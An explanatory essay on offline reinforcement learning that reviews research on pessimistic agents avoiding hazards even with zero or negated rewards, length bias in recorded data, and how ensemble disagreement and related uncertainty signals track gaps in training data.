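In the corridor, a lower confidence bound kept an agent out of lava that it knew nothing about. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports similar behavior in agents that learned from recordings. The researchers replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. Many of the agents still performed well, and some avoided failure for longer than agents trained on the true rewards. Agents normally learn from rewards what is harmful, so these agents must have avoided harm for some other reason.

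### Learning without new trials

An agent in offline reinforcement learning learns only from recorded data. The states and actions in that data are called the *data support*. Outside it, value estimates are guesses, and an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will often pick one whose estimate is too high.

van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, illustrate this with a factory job that could go to any of three machines. In the recordings, the first machine earns −3 and the second −5, so training lowers both estimates. The third machine never appears, so its estimate stays high and it looks like the best choice, although it is really the worst. An agent that could experiment would try the third machine and correct the mistake.

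*Pessimism* assigns low value to whatever the data do not cover. PEVI, the method in the simplest experiment by Li and colleagues, estimates the value of an action as

Q(s, a) = average recorded (reward + value of the next state) − β/√n(s, a)

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the recordings contain action a in state s, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The square root appears because the error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With β = 1, the penalty is 1 for an action recorded once, 0.1 for one recorded 100 times and 0.05 for one recorded 400 times. An action that was never recorded gets a default value, V_min, below any return the agent could really earn. (Large tasks rarely repeat a state exactly, so they need another measure of coverage, such as ensemble disagreement.)

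Pessimism also reduces how much data an agent needs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic agent can do about as well as any policy that the recordings cover well, whereas without pessimism the recordings must cover every policy the agent might consider. The drawback is that a pessimistic agent stays close to its data.

### Four hundred walks into lava

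The experiment used a five-by-five grid with walls, lava and a key. The agent could step forward, turn left or turn right, and each episode lasted 20 steps. Reaching the key earned a reward of 1, touching lava earned −1, and every other action earned −0.01 until the agent reached the key. After that, it could stay there without penalty.

The 500 recordings consisted of 100 copies of the best route to the key and 400 copies of a route into the lava. The researchers stopped a recording when the agent touched lava, but let it run to the end when the agent reached the key.

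An agent trained by *behavioral cloning*, which copies the most common recorded action in each state and ignores rewards, walked into the lava and earned −1.19. PEVI earned 0.92, the best possible return, whether it trained on the true rewards, zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or negated rewards.

The result with zero rewards can be worked out by hand. No action earns anything, so the two routes can differ only in how they end. The recordings that reach the key last all 20 steps, and the value after the last step is 0. The recordings that reach the lava stop early, in a state from which no recording continues, so that state gets the default value, which the researchers' formula sets at −1 when β = 0. PEVI passes these values back along each route, so at the fork the route to the lava is worth −1 and the route to the key is worth 0.

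Negated rewards are a harder test because the agent now gets 1 for entering lava and −1 for reaching the key. If we ignore the small rewards for other steps, a default of −5 makes the lava route worth 1 − 5 = −4 and the key route worth −1, so the agent still goes to the key. A default of −1 would make the lava route worth 0, and the agent would walk into the lava. Pessimism therefore has to be strong enough to outweigh the wrong reward.

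Li and colleagues point out that the grid involves no chance, so the default values were enough without the 1/√n penalty. The penalty would have favored the lava route. After the fork, each action on the lava route appears 400 times and each action on the key route 100 times, so with β = 1 the penalty per step is 0.05 on the lava route and 0.1 on the key route. Touching lava was the most common outcome in the data, but the agent had no data about what happens afterward.

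### Pessimism and shortened recordings

Li and colleagues attribute the result to two causes that only work together. One is a "survival instinct", the tendency of pessimistic agents to stay within their data over the long run. "Survival" here means staying where the recordings continue, whether or not anything outside them is harmful. Behavioral cloning also chooses recorded actions, but it doesn't look ahead to where the recordings end.

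The other cause is *length bias*, meaning that longer recordings in these data show better behavior. The bias exists because someone chose to stop recording at the lava. The data therefore still reflected that person's knowledge of the hazard, even though the altered rewards did not mark lava as bad.

By the same calculation, a different stopping rule would have changed the agent's behavior. Suppose all 400 lava recordings had run for 20 steps. With zero rewards and no penalty, both routes would have been worth 0, and with negated rewards the agent would have gone into the lava. If the researchers had instead stopped recordings at a harmless patch of flowers, the agent would have avoided the flowers.

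The paper generalizes the explanation in a theorem. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem: earn as much of the given reward as possible without leaving the data. Apart from some technical conditions, the theorem assumes that

- the recordings cover everything the best policy does,
- the algorithm is pessimistic enough, and
- the data have a *positive bias*, meaning that any policy that solves the constrained problem falls short of the best true return by at most ε.

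The learned policy then satisfies

best true return − its true return ≤ ε + O(ι)

and its discounted chance of leaving the data is at most ι. The term ι shrinks as the algorithm becomes more pessimistic and the dataset grows.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of positive bias. If every policy that stays within the data is good, then an algorithm only needs to stay within the data. The paper proves that several ordinary algorithms do so without an explicit constraint, which is less obvious. Its analysis ignores how hard it may be in practice to find a policy that stays within the data.

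If the data contain only safe states and some policy can stay within them, the theorem implies that the agent will, with high probability, visit only safe states, whatever rewards it is trained on.

### Sixteen thousand agents

The researchers trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms to find out how often this happens outside a small grid. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, in that training pushes the value of the agent's policy as low as the recordings allow. IQL and CQL are popular methods with weaker or less direct pessimism. The decision transformer predicts actions from a requested return and has no explicit pessimism.

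Fifteen of the datasets come from D4RL, a standard benchmark, and show three simulated bodies learning to run. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and their episodes end when they fall. HalfCheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps. Scores are scaled so that random behavior earns about 0 and an expert about 100. The table gives ATAC's average scores. "Medium" recordings come from one partly trained policy, "medium-replay" from many policies, and "medium-expert" from a mix of medium and expert behavior.

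| Recordings | Behavioral cloning | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

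The Hopper result in the first row is the most surprising. The true reward includes a bonus for every step the hopper stays upright, so the negated reward penalizes staying upright. The hopper in the recorded data fell after 457 steps on average. Agents trained on the true rewards lasted 808 steps, and agents trained on the negated rewards lasted 998 of a possible 1,000.

ATAC's settings help explain how an agent can tolerate such a penalty. They let value estimates fall to twice the discounted sum of the worst possible reward. If that reward is −1 per step and γ is 0.99, staying upright forever is worth −100 at worst, while an action outside the data can be valued as low as −200.

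Varied data weakened the effect. The medium-replay recordings contain many good and bad ways to keep going, so the agent needs correct rewards to choose among them. More variety can therefore make an agent worse if its rewards are wrong, even though it raises the best performance possible with correct rewards.

HalfCheetah's recordings all last equally long, so they have no length bias. On the medium recordings, agents with wrong rewards did about as well as behavioral cloning, and on the medium-expert recordings they did much worse. On HalfCheetah's expert recordings, however, ATAC scored at least 92 with every wrong reward, because the data contained little except expert behavior.

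The choice of algorithm also mattered. On Walker2d's medium recordings, CQL scored 81.4 with the original data and only 2.0 with zero rewards. Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues had deleted every transition in which Hopper or Walker2d fell, and this deletion, rather than the rewards, may have caused the drop. When they made the same deletion but kept the true rewards, CQL scored 2.1. They suspect that its training became unstable without any recorded endings. The deletion made little difference to ATAC on Hopper's medium recordings, where it scored 88.1 with true rewards.

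The researchers deleted recorded falls because these count as permitted endings, so an agent could fall into the lava while staying within its data. To delete them, the researchers had to know which transitions were falls. They also tuned the pessimism of each algorithm that had any, trying up to four settings for each dataset and type of reward and keeping the one with the best *true* score. A designer without the true rewards couldn't do this, so the table shows what pessimism can achieve more than what it would reliably achieve.

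### Robot arms that should finish early

In 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, a good agent finishes quickly instead of lasting as long as possible. Each dataset had 110 recordings, 10 from a working program and 100 from the same program with random noise added to its movements. Failed attempts stopped after 500 steps. The researchers marked successes as permanent endings, which the theory treats as infinitely long recordings. Without that mark, they note, successes and failures would have been the same length, and the data would generally have had no positive bias.

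Some of the Hopper results may have a simple explanation: random rewards between 0 and 1 give the agent more total reward the longer it stays upright. This can't explain the Meta-World results, because random and negated rewards there generally gave a higher total for a long failure than for a quick success.

Even so, ATAC trained on negated rewards succeeded in 92% of attempts to insert a peg with goals absent from the recordings, compared with 82% for ATAC trained on true rewards and 58% for behavioral cloning. But on a drawer-opening task, behavioral cloning succeeded in 88% of attempts, compared with 72% for ATAC trained on true rewards and 35% for ATAC trained on zero rewards.

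### Deleting every costly step

Li and colleagues tested the prediction about safe data on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, in which a simulated point or car moves among hazards and incurs a cost for unsafe behavior. They deleted every transition that had a cost, so the agents had no examples of harm and no cost signal, and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest with the true task rewards.

The baseline for each dataset is the best specialized method, which learned from all the recordings, including their costs. Costs are scaled so that an agent counts as safe if its cost is 1 or below. The table shows six of the 16 datasets, with reward first and cost second.

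| Task | ATAC | PSPI | Best specialized method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, push 1 | 0.18 / 0.51 | 0.20 / 0.85 | 0.33 / 0.86 |
| Point, button 2 | 0.14 / 0.89 | 0.19 / 1.29 | 0.15 / 1.51 |
| Car, goal 1 | 0.50 / 0.99 | 0.41 / 0.78 | 0.47 / 0.78 |
| Point, goal 2 | 0.55 / 2.30 | 0.45 / 2.55 | 0.40 / 1.31 |
| Point, circle 1 | 0.40 / 2.79 | 0.34 / 2.39 | 0.59 / 0.69 |
| Car, circle 1 | 0.66 / 5.51 | 0.64 / 5.92 | 0.60 / 1.73 |

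ATAC was safe on nine of the 16 datasets, PSPI on six, and the best specialized method on seven. That is a good result for a method that only deletes data, though it comes from three training runs per dataset.

On the four circle tasks, ATAC's costs ranged from 2.79 to 5.96. The researchers suggest that these datasets are hard to learn safely from, since other methods struggled too. But on the first circle task for the point agent, a specialized method earned a higher reward than ATAC and stayed within the cost limit. Information about harm apparently helped there in a way that removing harmful examples did not. This may be because deleting a costly step leaves the steps around it in the data, and a network may extrapolate across the gap.

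### Low value without knowledge of harm

In the corridor, the informed agent valued lava at −1.00 because it had fallen in many times. The zero-reward agent on the grid can also value lava at −1, but because no recording continues from there. You can't tell from these values alone which agent had learned about harm, so when training was pessimistic, a low value for a hazard is weak evidence that the agent recognizes it.

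Moving the lava would distinguish between the two explanations, and the grid agent would fail this test. Its state consists only of its position and the direction it faces, on a map that never changes. If someone put lava on the route to the key, the agent's input would stay the same, so it would walk into the lava.

Some designers deliberately treat unfamiliar actions as unsafe. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) describes training an agent to predict costs above a chosen threshold for both unsafe and unfamiliar actions. This makes sense as a precaution, but a high predicted cost then doesn't show whether an action is unsafe or just unfamiliar.

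An engineer might reply that an agent that never enters lava is safe whether or not it knows that lava is harmful. Recognition may also be hard to teach, because the agent needs examples of harm. Li and colleagues mention medicine, where collecting such examples could mean harming patients. Their project page, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, recommends the approach for settings where unsafe data would be costly, infeasible or unethical to collect.

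The reply is convincing if the recordings are safe and the agent can do its job without departing from the behavior they show. It can fail when the data contain harmful actions that don't end the recording. A driver who speeds past a school usually completes the trip, so that recording is as long as a careful driver's. Pessimism gives an agent no reason to avoid speeding, and a reward for arriving early would encourage it. Designers can delete such recordings, but only if they already know which actions are harmful.

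The other failure occurs when the agent needs a safe action that nobody recorded. Suppose its usual route floods, and the only recorded alternative causes minor damage worth −0.3. An unrecorded side path is safe and worth 0.9, but the pessimistic agent values it at −1, so it takes the damaging route. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes this drawback of pessimism: the agent avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high. If an accident pushes the agent into a state with no recorded actions, PEVI gives every action the same default value, so the agent has no basis for choosing between lava and solid ground.

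Li and colleagues warn that even training on the right reward can produce the wrong behavior if the bias in the data conflicts with what the user wants.

Another approach is to give the agent evidence about harm. *OSIL* (2026) learns a cost function from recordings that someone marked as undesirable, and uses it to train a safer policy. The learned costs matched the true ones in most of the environments tested, and the method still worked when some recordings were marked wrongly. Such an agent at least has data from which it could learn to recognize a hazard.

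### Wrong rewards as a control

Researchers can use the same manipulation to test other claims that an agent recognizes danger. They train a second agent on the same recordings with altered rewards, then compare how often the two agents enter the hazard. If the second agent avoids it equally well, the first agent may still have learned about harm from its rewards, but its avoidance is not evidence that it did.

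If only the first agent avoids the hazard, the rewards made a difference. That agent may still have learned to avoid a location rather than the hazard itself, so a test that moves the hazard is also needed. The control also doesn't remove information about harm that entered the data through stopping rules or deleted recordings.

Li and colleagues propose a number for how much a dataset helps an agent with wrong rewards:

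estimated positive bias = J* / max(J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0)

J* is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are the true returns of agents trained on each wrong reward. If J* is 100, ATAC's worst score of 91.5 on Hopper's medium recordings gives a bias of 100/(100 − 91.5), or about 12. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert recordings, the worst score of 41.0 gives 100/59, or about 1.7. On Hopper's expert recordings, the worst score is above 100, so the bias is infinite. A claim that an agent learned from its rewards is therefore much easier to support with the HalfCheetah data than with either Hopper dataset.

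The number depends on the algorithm as well as the data, and it measures overall return. How often the agent falls into lava under each reward is more informative for a claim about avoiding lava.

Versions of this control predate the theory. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) reports that agents trained on zero or constant rewards often did nearly as well on D4RL as agents trained on the true rewards. It explains that algorithms that stay close to expert recordings will act like the expert whatever the reward. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) reports an exception in a maze where the recorded agent traveled to random goals. Performance there fell sharply without the true rewards, as one would expect when the data contain many equally ordinary ways to keep moving.

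The zero-reward control is also useful to researchers who learn a reward function from human preferences, because the learned function can appear to work well on a dataset where any reward would produce good results. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a zero-reward score beside the true-reward score for every offline task, and warns that algorithms largely ignore rewards when all the recordings come from experts.

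van Remmerden and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which length reveals nothing and the reward is exactly right. Every recording of a factory schedule has the same number of steps, one for each operation, and the reward measures how much each decision delays completion. Recordings of random schedules, which covered more states and actions, produced better agents than recordings made with stronger scheduling methods. The researchers attribute this to the equal lengths and the exact reward. Varied data can therefore be an asset when the reward is right, and the warning from Hopper's medium-replay recordings applies when it is wrong.

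## What ensemble disagreement measures in offline learning

On the lava grid, a pessimistic agent could count how often each action appeared in the recordings. In larger tasks, designers often use the disagreement of an ensemble of Q-networks instead. The agent then maximizes a lower confidence bound, which protects it only if the networks disagree wherever the data don't determine the outcome. It makes little sense to ask whether disagreement tracks danger unless it tracks missing data.

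An agent's value estimates can be uncertain even before it reaches situations missing from its data. Suppose a robot's recordings show it going through a doorway a thousand times but never crossing the room beyond. The value of going through the doorway depends on what happens in the room, so a sound measure of uncertainty about Q should be high at the doorway despite the thousand examples.

### Learning from later estimates

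Each recorded step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. It doesn't include the total reward that would follow under the policy in training, because that policy may act differently from the one that produced the recordings. The training algorithm fills this gap with the network's own estimate for the next step, a technique called *bootstrapping*. It moves Q(s, a) toward the target

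y = r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action the policy would take in the next state. In the corridor, the first step right earns nothing immediately. If the network currently estimates the second step at 0.6, the target for the first is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Once the estimate for the second step reaches its true value of 1, the target becomes 0.9.

If the recordings contain no example of π(s′) in state s′, the value estimate for that action is a guess. Training then copies the guess back to earlier states, discounted by γ at each step.

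Every network in an ensemble makes its own guesses, so the designer has to choose which guesses each network learns from. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, compare two rules. With *independent targets*, network i learns only from its own next estimate:

yᵢ = r + γ × Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

The algorithm computes the lower confidence bound afterward, from the finished estimates. With a *shared pessimistic target*, all the networks learn from a single number that already includes the penalty:

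y = r + γ × (mean of Qᵢ(s′, π(s′)) − standard deviation of Qᵢ(s′, π(s′)))

Some algorithms use the lowest estimate instead. Sharing was more common when the paper appeared, and it looks more cautious because it applies a penalty at every step.

### Spread before or after passing back

Ghasemipour and colleagues analyzed both rules for infinitely wide networks, an idealization in which training follows exact formulas. Once training has run long enough, the two lower bounds differ only in their penalties. Let dᵢ be the part of network i's estimates that comes from its random starting weights and survives one round of fitting the data. Let B be the operation that passes numbers back from later steps to earlier ones. Then

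penalty with independent targets = standard deviation of B(dᵢ)

penalty with a shared target = B(standard deviation of dᵢ)

A small example shows why the order matters. Two networks each estimate an early step and a later one. For network 1, the leftover dᵢ is 0.1 at the early step and 0.5 at the later step. For network 2, it is −0.1 at the early step and −0.5 at the later step. The standard deviations across the two networks are therefore 0.1 and 0.5. The table shows the early step's penalty for two weights on the later step, with discounting included.

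| Weight on the later step | Network 1 | Network 2 | Penalty, independent targets | Penalty, shared target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 | −0.55 | 0.55 | 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 |
| −0.9 | 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35 |

The order matters here only if the weight is negative. In that case, the two networks end up at −0.35 and 0.35, and their standard deviation is 0.35. The shared rule instead multiplies the standard deviation by the negative weight, which gives a penalty of −0.35. Subtracting this penalty raises the estimate, so disagreement between the networks makes the action more attractive to the agent.

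Negative weights are a normal result of extrapolation. If you draw a straight line through the estimates at positions 1 and 2 and extend it to position 0, you get twice the first estimate minus the second. Raising the second estimate therefore lowers the extrapolated one.

Independent targets rule out such a bonus, because a standard deviation can't be negative. But they guarantee only that the bound is no higher than the ensemble's mean, which may be far too high.

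The derivation also shows a limit on using disagreement as a warning. With a shared target, all the networks fit the same numbers in every round, so their spread is the same after the thousandth round as after the first. Ignorance about later steps changes the mean but not the spread, so measuring this ensemble's disagreement at the doorway would not reveal the unexplored room.

### 221 simulations with a bonus

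To check that the problem doesn't depend on infinite width, the researchers simulated 1,000 small datasets and used linear models in place of networks. Each dataset had 25 random transitions, with 30 numbers describing the state and 30 the action. In 221 of the 1,000 runs, the shared target turned the intended penalty into a bonus.

Before counting, the researchers removed runs in which training could diverge. They don't report how many runs remained, so the share among those runs is at least 22.1% and may be higher. But a run counted if even one of its 25 next steps received a bonus. The result shows that the flaw is easy to produce, but not that a fifth of all penalties have the wrong sign.

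In a more natural example, the shared target did little harm. An agent moved along a line from −1 to 1 and earned a reward near the right-hand end. The researchers deleted all recorded steps that began or ended in the middle third, then evaluated a policy that always moved right by 0.1. The policy's value should be fairly certain to the right of the gap but uncertain to the left, even in well-recorded places, because the policy still has to cross the gap.

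An ensemble of 64 networks with independent targets produced this pattern, which the doorway example requires. The lower bounds from shared targets also looked reasonable here.

### Ants in a maze

The difference was much larger on hard tasks. Ghasemipour and colleagues built MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients), an offline method that trains a policy to maximize the lower confidence bound of an ensemble with independent targets. They tested it on mazes from the D4RL benchmark, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk from one corner to the opposite one. The training data are recordings of the robot running along arbitrary paths, and it is rewarded only near the goal. The agent therefore has to combine pieces of different recordings into a route that may not appear in any of them.

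The table compares MSG with published scores for CQL and IQL. "Play" and "diverse" are two sets of recordings.

| Maze | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Switching MSG to shared targets, a two-line code change, made agents fail completely in the medium and large mazes, whether they used 4 networks or 64. On the easier running tasks, such as Hopper and HalfCheetah, 4 networks that shared a lower bound did worse than a single network. Sharing the lowest estimate instead worked as well as independent targets with 4 networks, but with 64 it did much worse on 7 of the 12 datasets.

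More networks helped in the large mazes but made no noticeable difference on the running tasks. The researchers attribute this to the running datasets resembling demonstrations of one way to behave, while the maze data are varied enough for a larger ensemble to be useful.

They also note that an ensemble's estimates for unrecorded actions depend on what the networks can learn from the recorded ones. If the data contain only expert behavior, the networks have no examples of poor actions to generalize from, and their spread becomes unreliable. MSG then needs a second penalty, which lowers the value of the policy's own actions relative to the recorded ones. The memorizing agent in the corridor example was in a similar position. Its five networks disagreed about the lava because the example assumed they would, and real networks might not.

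The maze scores are only indirect evidence about disagreement, since they measure how well an agent acts on the bound. On the large maze with "play" recordings, the best agent used no second penalty, so all of its pessimism came from the ensemble. The best settings subtracted four or eight standard deviations. The researchers found them by testing several settings in the maze itself, so an engineer with only recordings would have to guess how much to subtract.

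### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of 64 separate networks trained at about a ninth of the speed of a single network. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three designs from other areas of machine learning that need less computation. One gives a single network many outputs, another feeds several copies of the input through one network, and the third slightly adjusts a shared set of weights for each member. The many-output design with 64 members ran at 88% of a single network's speed.

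All three were competitive on the running tasks but failed in the mazes with most settings. Members that share most of their weights probably produce similar estimates, like the dropout estimates that Sedlmeier and colleagues found too similar. The members of the ensemble that did well in that study also shared most of one network, but they only had to detect that the start and goal had moved, while the maze agent had to compare actions at every step.

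An agent that has learned a model of its environment can get several estimates of a state's value without an ensemble. The first comes directly from its value function. For the second, the agent simulates one step with the model and adds the predicted reward to the discounted value of the predicted state. Simulating more steps gives further estimates. If the model and the value function are accurate, all the estimates agree. If the value function instead gives 0.7 at the start of the corridor while the model predicts a step to a state worth 1, the second estimate is 0.9 after discounting, and the two have a standard deviation of 0.1.

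In *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022) tested this signal on five video games with generated levels. It behaved as a novelty signal would. It was low on the training levels, however many there were, and higher on unseen levels, where it fell as the number of training levels grew.

Filos and colleagues also removed one corner of a small grid from the training data. With one imagined step, the signal was high near the missing corner, and with more steps it spread to cells further away. The signal can therefore reflect gaps in the data that an agent might reach several steps later. But if the model and the value function make the same mistake, their estimates agree and the signal stays low.

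### A value function with a known answer

Another way to find gaps in the recordings is to give a network a practice problem with a known answer. If the recordings contain enough information to solve it, they should also contain enough to evaluate the real policy. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a method called UVU.

They start with a network g that has random weights and never trains. They treat its outputs as if they were the correct values for some task, and work out the reward that would make them correct:

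synthetic reward = g(s, a) − γ × g(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the policy would take next. If g is 0.5 now and 0.2 at the next step, and γ is 0.7, the reward is 0.5 − 0.14 = 0.36. Moving the last term to the other side gives g(s, a) = reward + γ × g(s′, a′). This is the Bellman equation, so g is a correct value function for this invented reward.

A second network, u, starts from different random weights. It learns from the synthetic rewards by bootstrapping on the recorded steps, just as a Q-network learns from real rewards. The uncertainty is its squared error:

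uncertainty = (u(s, a) − g(s, a))²

The paper illustrates the method with a chain of states. The recordings contain only action *a*, which leads from each state to the next. The policy being evaluated takes *a* in the first two states and an unrecorded action, *b*, in the third.

Suppose g gives *b* a value of 1.0, while u happens to start at 0.2. No recorded step corrects that error of −0.8. In the second state, u learns the synthetic reward plus 0.7 times its own wrong estimate for *b*, so its error there is 0.7 × −0.8 = −0.56. In the first state, the error is 0.7 × −0.56 = −0.39. The uncertainties are the squares of these errors, which are 0.15, 0.31 and 0.64 from the first state to the third. They rise as the agent approaches the gap, and are already above zero two steps before it.

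If the policy took *a* every time, the recordings would cover its whole future. The network u could then recover g exactly, and the uncertainty would be zero throughout.

*Random network distillation*, a popular novelty detector, also compares a trained network with a fixed random one, but it trains u to copy g directly on the recorded states and actions, without bootstrapping. In the chain, its error is zero in the first two states and appears only at *b*. It therefore measures one-step novelty, which means it can detect an unfamiliar action but not a familiar action that leads to unfamiliar situations.

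Uncertainty about the whole future also has a limited range, because each step multiplies the error by the discount factor γ. An error ten steps away shrinks to about 3% of its size when γ is 0.7, and to about 90% when γ is 0.99.

### Turning down tasks

Zanger and colleagues tested whether agents could use such signals to avoid tasks they would perform badly on. Each task took place in a grid world with four doors of different colors, where the agent had to open the door of a given color. Opening the right door earned a reward of 1 and moved the agent to a random place, so a good agent could do this many times in a 50-step episode.

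The researchers recorded a trained agent on tasks where the target door was in the south or west wall. When the door was in the north or east wall, they had an untrained random network choose the actions instead. The recordings therefore included both kinds of task but showed competent behavior only in the first.

At the start of each test episode, a new agent trained on these recordings could reject four of six colors. It then received one of the remaining two as its task. In most versions, the agent rejected the colors with the highest uncertainty. The table shows the average reward on the smallest and largest grids.

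| How the agent chose what to reject | Smallest grid | Largest grid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Plain novelty | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Novelty added to later estimates | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

UVU did about as well as an ensemble of 35 Q-networks. The scores come from the best point in each training run, which inflates them for every method. The comparison didn't include an agent that rejected the colors with the lowest estimated value, so the results don't show how much uncertainty estimates add to the value estimates an ordinary Q-network already provides.

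Plain novelty failed because the recordings contained most combinations of starting position and task. At the start, a novelty detector rates a task with a door in the north wall as just as familiar as one with a door in the south wall. But the new agent tries to reach the north door, while the recorded agent moved aimlessly, so within a few steps the new agent takes actions that are not in the recordings. A signal has to include those later steps to distinguish the tasks.

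Rejecting tasks by novelty did worse than rejecting them at random, so it must have tended to reject the wrong ones, possibly because an untrained network often gets stuck repeating the same moves. The failed recordings would then contain the same few situations many times, making those tasks look especially familiar.

Researchers can treat novelty as a reward and train a second Q-network to predict its future total. But training computes these rewards only for recorded steps, where novelty is low because the detector trained on them, so unrecorded actions never contribute. Zanger and colleagues therefore also tested a version that adds each action's novelty to the second network's estimate, so that it enters the targets for earlier steps. That version scored 10.41 on the smallest grid. The novelty detector already provided the necessary information, but without this addition, training did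 not pass it back to the start of the task.

The ensembles in the table used *randomized prior networks*. Each member adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a trainable one:

Qᵢ(s, a) = fᵢ(s, a) + c × pᵢ(s, a)

Here fᵢ is trained, pᵢ is random and stays fixed, and c sets the strength of pᵢ. Suppose c is 1 and the correct value of a recorded action is 0.9. If p₁ is 0.4 and p₂ is −0.3, then f₁ learns 0.5 and f₂ learns 1.2, so both members output 0.9. For an unrecorded action, nothing trains fᵢ to cancel pᵢ, so the members are likely to keep disagreeing. This makes disagreement a better measure of missing data, but its size depends on c. The researchers tried values from 0.1 to 10 on the largest grid and chose 1.

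None of the rejected tasks was dangerous. An agent that attempted a task with a door in the north wall lost only the chance of a reward, and the researchers labeled no task as harmful. The agent rejected the right colors, which shows that a signal can identify tasks the data cover poorly. If the recordings had shown an agent competently opening a door into a fire, with no penalty in the recorded rewards, the new agent would probably have accepted that task with low uncertainty.

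### Disagreement without rewards

In infinitely wide networks, UVU and an ensemble measure the same thing. Zanger and colleagues prove that

average of ½ × (u − g)² = variance of Q across the ensemble

The factor of ½ appears because the random starting weights of both u and g contribute to the error, while each Q-network has only one set. A version of UVU with M outputs corresponds to an ensemble of M + 1 networks, even though its outputs share most of a network.

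In the proof, the formula for an ensemble's mean contains the recorded rewards, but the formula for its spread, or disagreement, doesn't. The spread depends on which states and actions the recordings contain, the policy, the discount and the design of the network. If someone changed the reward for entering lava from −1 to 1 in the recordings and kept the policy fixed, the mean would change but the spread would stay exactly the same.

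In this idealized setting, then, harm can affect disagreement only through the policy's choice of actions. The same is true of UVU in practice, because it trains on synthetic rewards and the real rewards affect it only by shaping the policy. UVU rejected tasks about as well as the large ensemble, so the ensemble could have succeeded even if its disagreement contained no information about rewards.

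*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves the counterpart for one-step predictions. In infinitely wide networks, the error of random network distillation, which measures novelty, equals the variance of an ensemble trained on ordinary labels, which measures disagreement. Neither quantity depends on what the labels are.

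The same paper compares ensembles with Bayesian inference, which starts from explicit prior beliefs and updates them with data. The spread of an ordinary ensemble generally doesn't equal Bayesian uncertainty, even when its networks are infinitely wide. Replacing the fixed random network with a specially constructed one gives exact agreement with Bayesian inference.

These theorems may describe real ensembles poorly. Infinitely wide networks of this type don't learn new features from data, while real ones do, so rewards can influence which inputs a real ensemble treats as similar and therefore where its members disagree. The proof for UVU also assumes a fixed policy, but the policy in the experiments changed during training.

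Ghasemipour and colleagues found a sign that the idealization matters. They trained increasingly wide networks on the line with the missing middle third. The spread became very small and the useful pattern faded under the scaling that the theory assumes. The pattern survived even in the widest networks under a different scaling, which lets wide networks keep learning features. They suspect feature learning makes the difference, but have no rigorous explanation. The ensembles people use in practice may therefore measure ignorance better than the ones theorists can analyze.

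### Ignorance that more data can't reduce

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which ensemble disagreement misses ignorance completely. The corridor can be used to build a similar case. Suppose that every recorded step goes right, and that the cell on the left contains either lava or treasure, with equal probability. Even a million more recorded steps to the right would reveal nothing about the left-hand cell, but a single step left would show what it contains.

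The uncertainty is epistemic, but more data of the same kind will never reduce it. Young calls it *mechanism-reducible*, meaning only a different way of collecting data can remove it. An offline agent can't collect any data, so it may be unable to remove this uncertainty about any hazard missing from the recordings.

Whether the networks disagree about the left-hand cell depends on how they were trained. Suppose they were trained on many identical-looking simulated corridors, half with lava worth −1 in the left-hand cell and half with treasure worth 1. The best single prediction for that cell is then 0. With good training, every network predicts 0, so their disagreement disappears even though none of them can distinguish lava from treasure.

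Young tested a similar problem with ensembles of eight small networks. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout, but the ensembles' estimate of it became less accurate with training, falling from 0.231 nats after 10 steps to 0.00035 after 30,000.

Networks that train on one fixed dataset have a different problem. Young analyzes linear models with more weights than data points, where many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. The variance of the ensemble's predictions for a new input x is

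variance = α² × ‖the part of x that the data leave undetermined‖²

where α is the scale of the random starting weights. In a test with 60 weights, 20 data points and 256 models, the formula was accurate to within about 2%.

The second factor is zero for inputs that the data fully determine and grows as an input departs from those inputs, so disagreement does show where data are missing. But programmers choose the first factor, α, for technical reasons, and doubling it doubles the standard deviation everywhere, even though the data are the same.

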